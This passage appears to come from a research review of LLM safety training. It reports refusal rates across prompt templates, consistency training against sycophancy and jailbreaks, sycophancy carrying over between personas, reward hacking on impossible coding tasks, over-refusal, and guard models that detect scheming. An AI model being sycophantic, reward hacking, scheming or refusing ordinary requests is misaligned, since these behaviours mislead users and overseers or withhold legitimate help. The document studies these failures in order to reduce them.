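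| Template at test time | Original model, harmful answers | Repaired model, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| Chat | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Custom | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A simpler reading of the 19.7% is that the student copied its teacher almost perfectly, including its weaknesses, whereas Guo and colleagues treat the figure as a limit on how well any repair can last. The original model answers harmful prompts 11 times as often in plain text as in chat, although they describe its refusals as largely independent of the template. The original Gemma model answered 2.4% of harmful prompts under the chat template and 49.9% under the custom one.

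The template used for the repair mattered more than the amount of data. Repairing the Llama model with 6,500 examples in the chat template brought harmful answers in chat down to 1.8%. Repairing it in plain text, with the same teachers, loss and number of examples, left the rate at 26.0%, which is fairly direct evidence that training inputs determine where refusals return. With 512 plain-text examples, the rate was 41.6%. Each repair used a single template, so the obvious next step is to mix several.

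### Training for the same answer to different prompts

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to a clean prompt and to a version that adds something irrelevant, such as a user's wrong guess. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared training the model to match its outputs across the two prompts with training it to match its internal activations. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but matching outputs worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

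Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used on-policy distillation to train a model to answer an altered prompt as it would the clean one. The student answers the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model scores each token of that answer as a response to the clean prompt. Averaged over three models, the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. Supervised training on answers to the clean prompts reduced it only to 11.2%, and in one case lowered the score on a maths test by 28 points. Against an attacker trained separately on each model, models trained on-policy resisted about 99% of attempts on new harmful requests, compared with 87% for those trained with supervision.

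The loss is the reverse KL divergence between the student's distribution on the altered prompt and the teacher's on the clean one. It is lowest when the two distributions match, so the ideal student's outputs are as varied as the teacher's. Consistency across prompts therefore doesn't require narrow outputs. For example, a model could give many different correct explanations and still ignore the user's guess every time.

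The result also depends on the clean prompt being the one the model handles well. If a model refuses one wording 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, training it to treat both the same way raises refusals if the first wording is the target and lowers them by just as much if the second is.

Bad behaviour learned under one prompt can also appear under others. Besides their reinforcement learning experiments, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy, under 15 system prompts. They measured how much more often each behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under other prompts. This gap tended to be smaller when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between the gap and the distance from the default state averaged 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other.

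Zhao and colleagues also reduced the gap in sycophancy between the role in which a model learned it and other roles. They first trained the model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under the mentor prompt. The gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, making sycophancy almost as common in the other roles. A developer who wants a consistent character should therefore expect faults learned in one role to appear in others. All of these tests used fixed system prompts, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds when a character develops over a long conversation.

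### Varied inputs compared with varied outputs

The largest test of training on varied situations is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across 12 domains. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

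The variety of training domains may not explain the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained only on health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behaviour can therefore spread from one domain to very different ones. The averages don't show that one domain works better than twelve, because the two sets of evaluations differ. To isolate the effect of variety, the trainers would have to change only the number of domains and keep the number and quality of conversations fixed.

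*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared two setups for guard models, which flag bad responses but don't write them. One was a single guard trained on six extra datasets, and the other pooled the flags of six guards trained on one extra dataset each. The single guard detected scheming better, but some of its other results were worse.

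There is even less evidence on varied outputs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that every preference-training method except ORPO made responses less varied than supervised fine-tuning had. ORPO also generalised worst, as measured by mistaken refusals and mistaken acceptances. Varied outputs therefore don't guarantee robustness, but the methods differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that the variety caused ORPO's weakness.

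*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models gave fewer distinct answers even to questions they had never solved. The tendency to concentrate on one answer had spread from prompts where that answer was right to prompts where it was wrong. If refusals behave the same way, safety training could make a model more consistently make the same decision about an unfamiliar request without making that decision any better.

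None of these experiments changes only the spread of a model's outputs and then measures its behaviour on paraphrases, other languages, different personas or late turns of a conversation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a design that could be adapted to do this. It tests whether less varied refusals affect how strongly a model later reverts, by pairing the same harmful prompts with four sets of refusals: a single fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, a model's own refusals, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles.

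A researcher could make versions of each of those four sets with one, ten or a hundred wordings of each request, keeping the number of training examples the same. Sampling several responses for each unseen wording, language and persona would then help separate variation between inputs from sampling noise. Including harmless requests in the test would reveal whether a model had become consistent by refusing everything.
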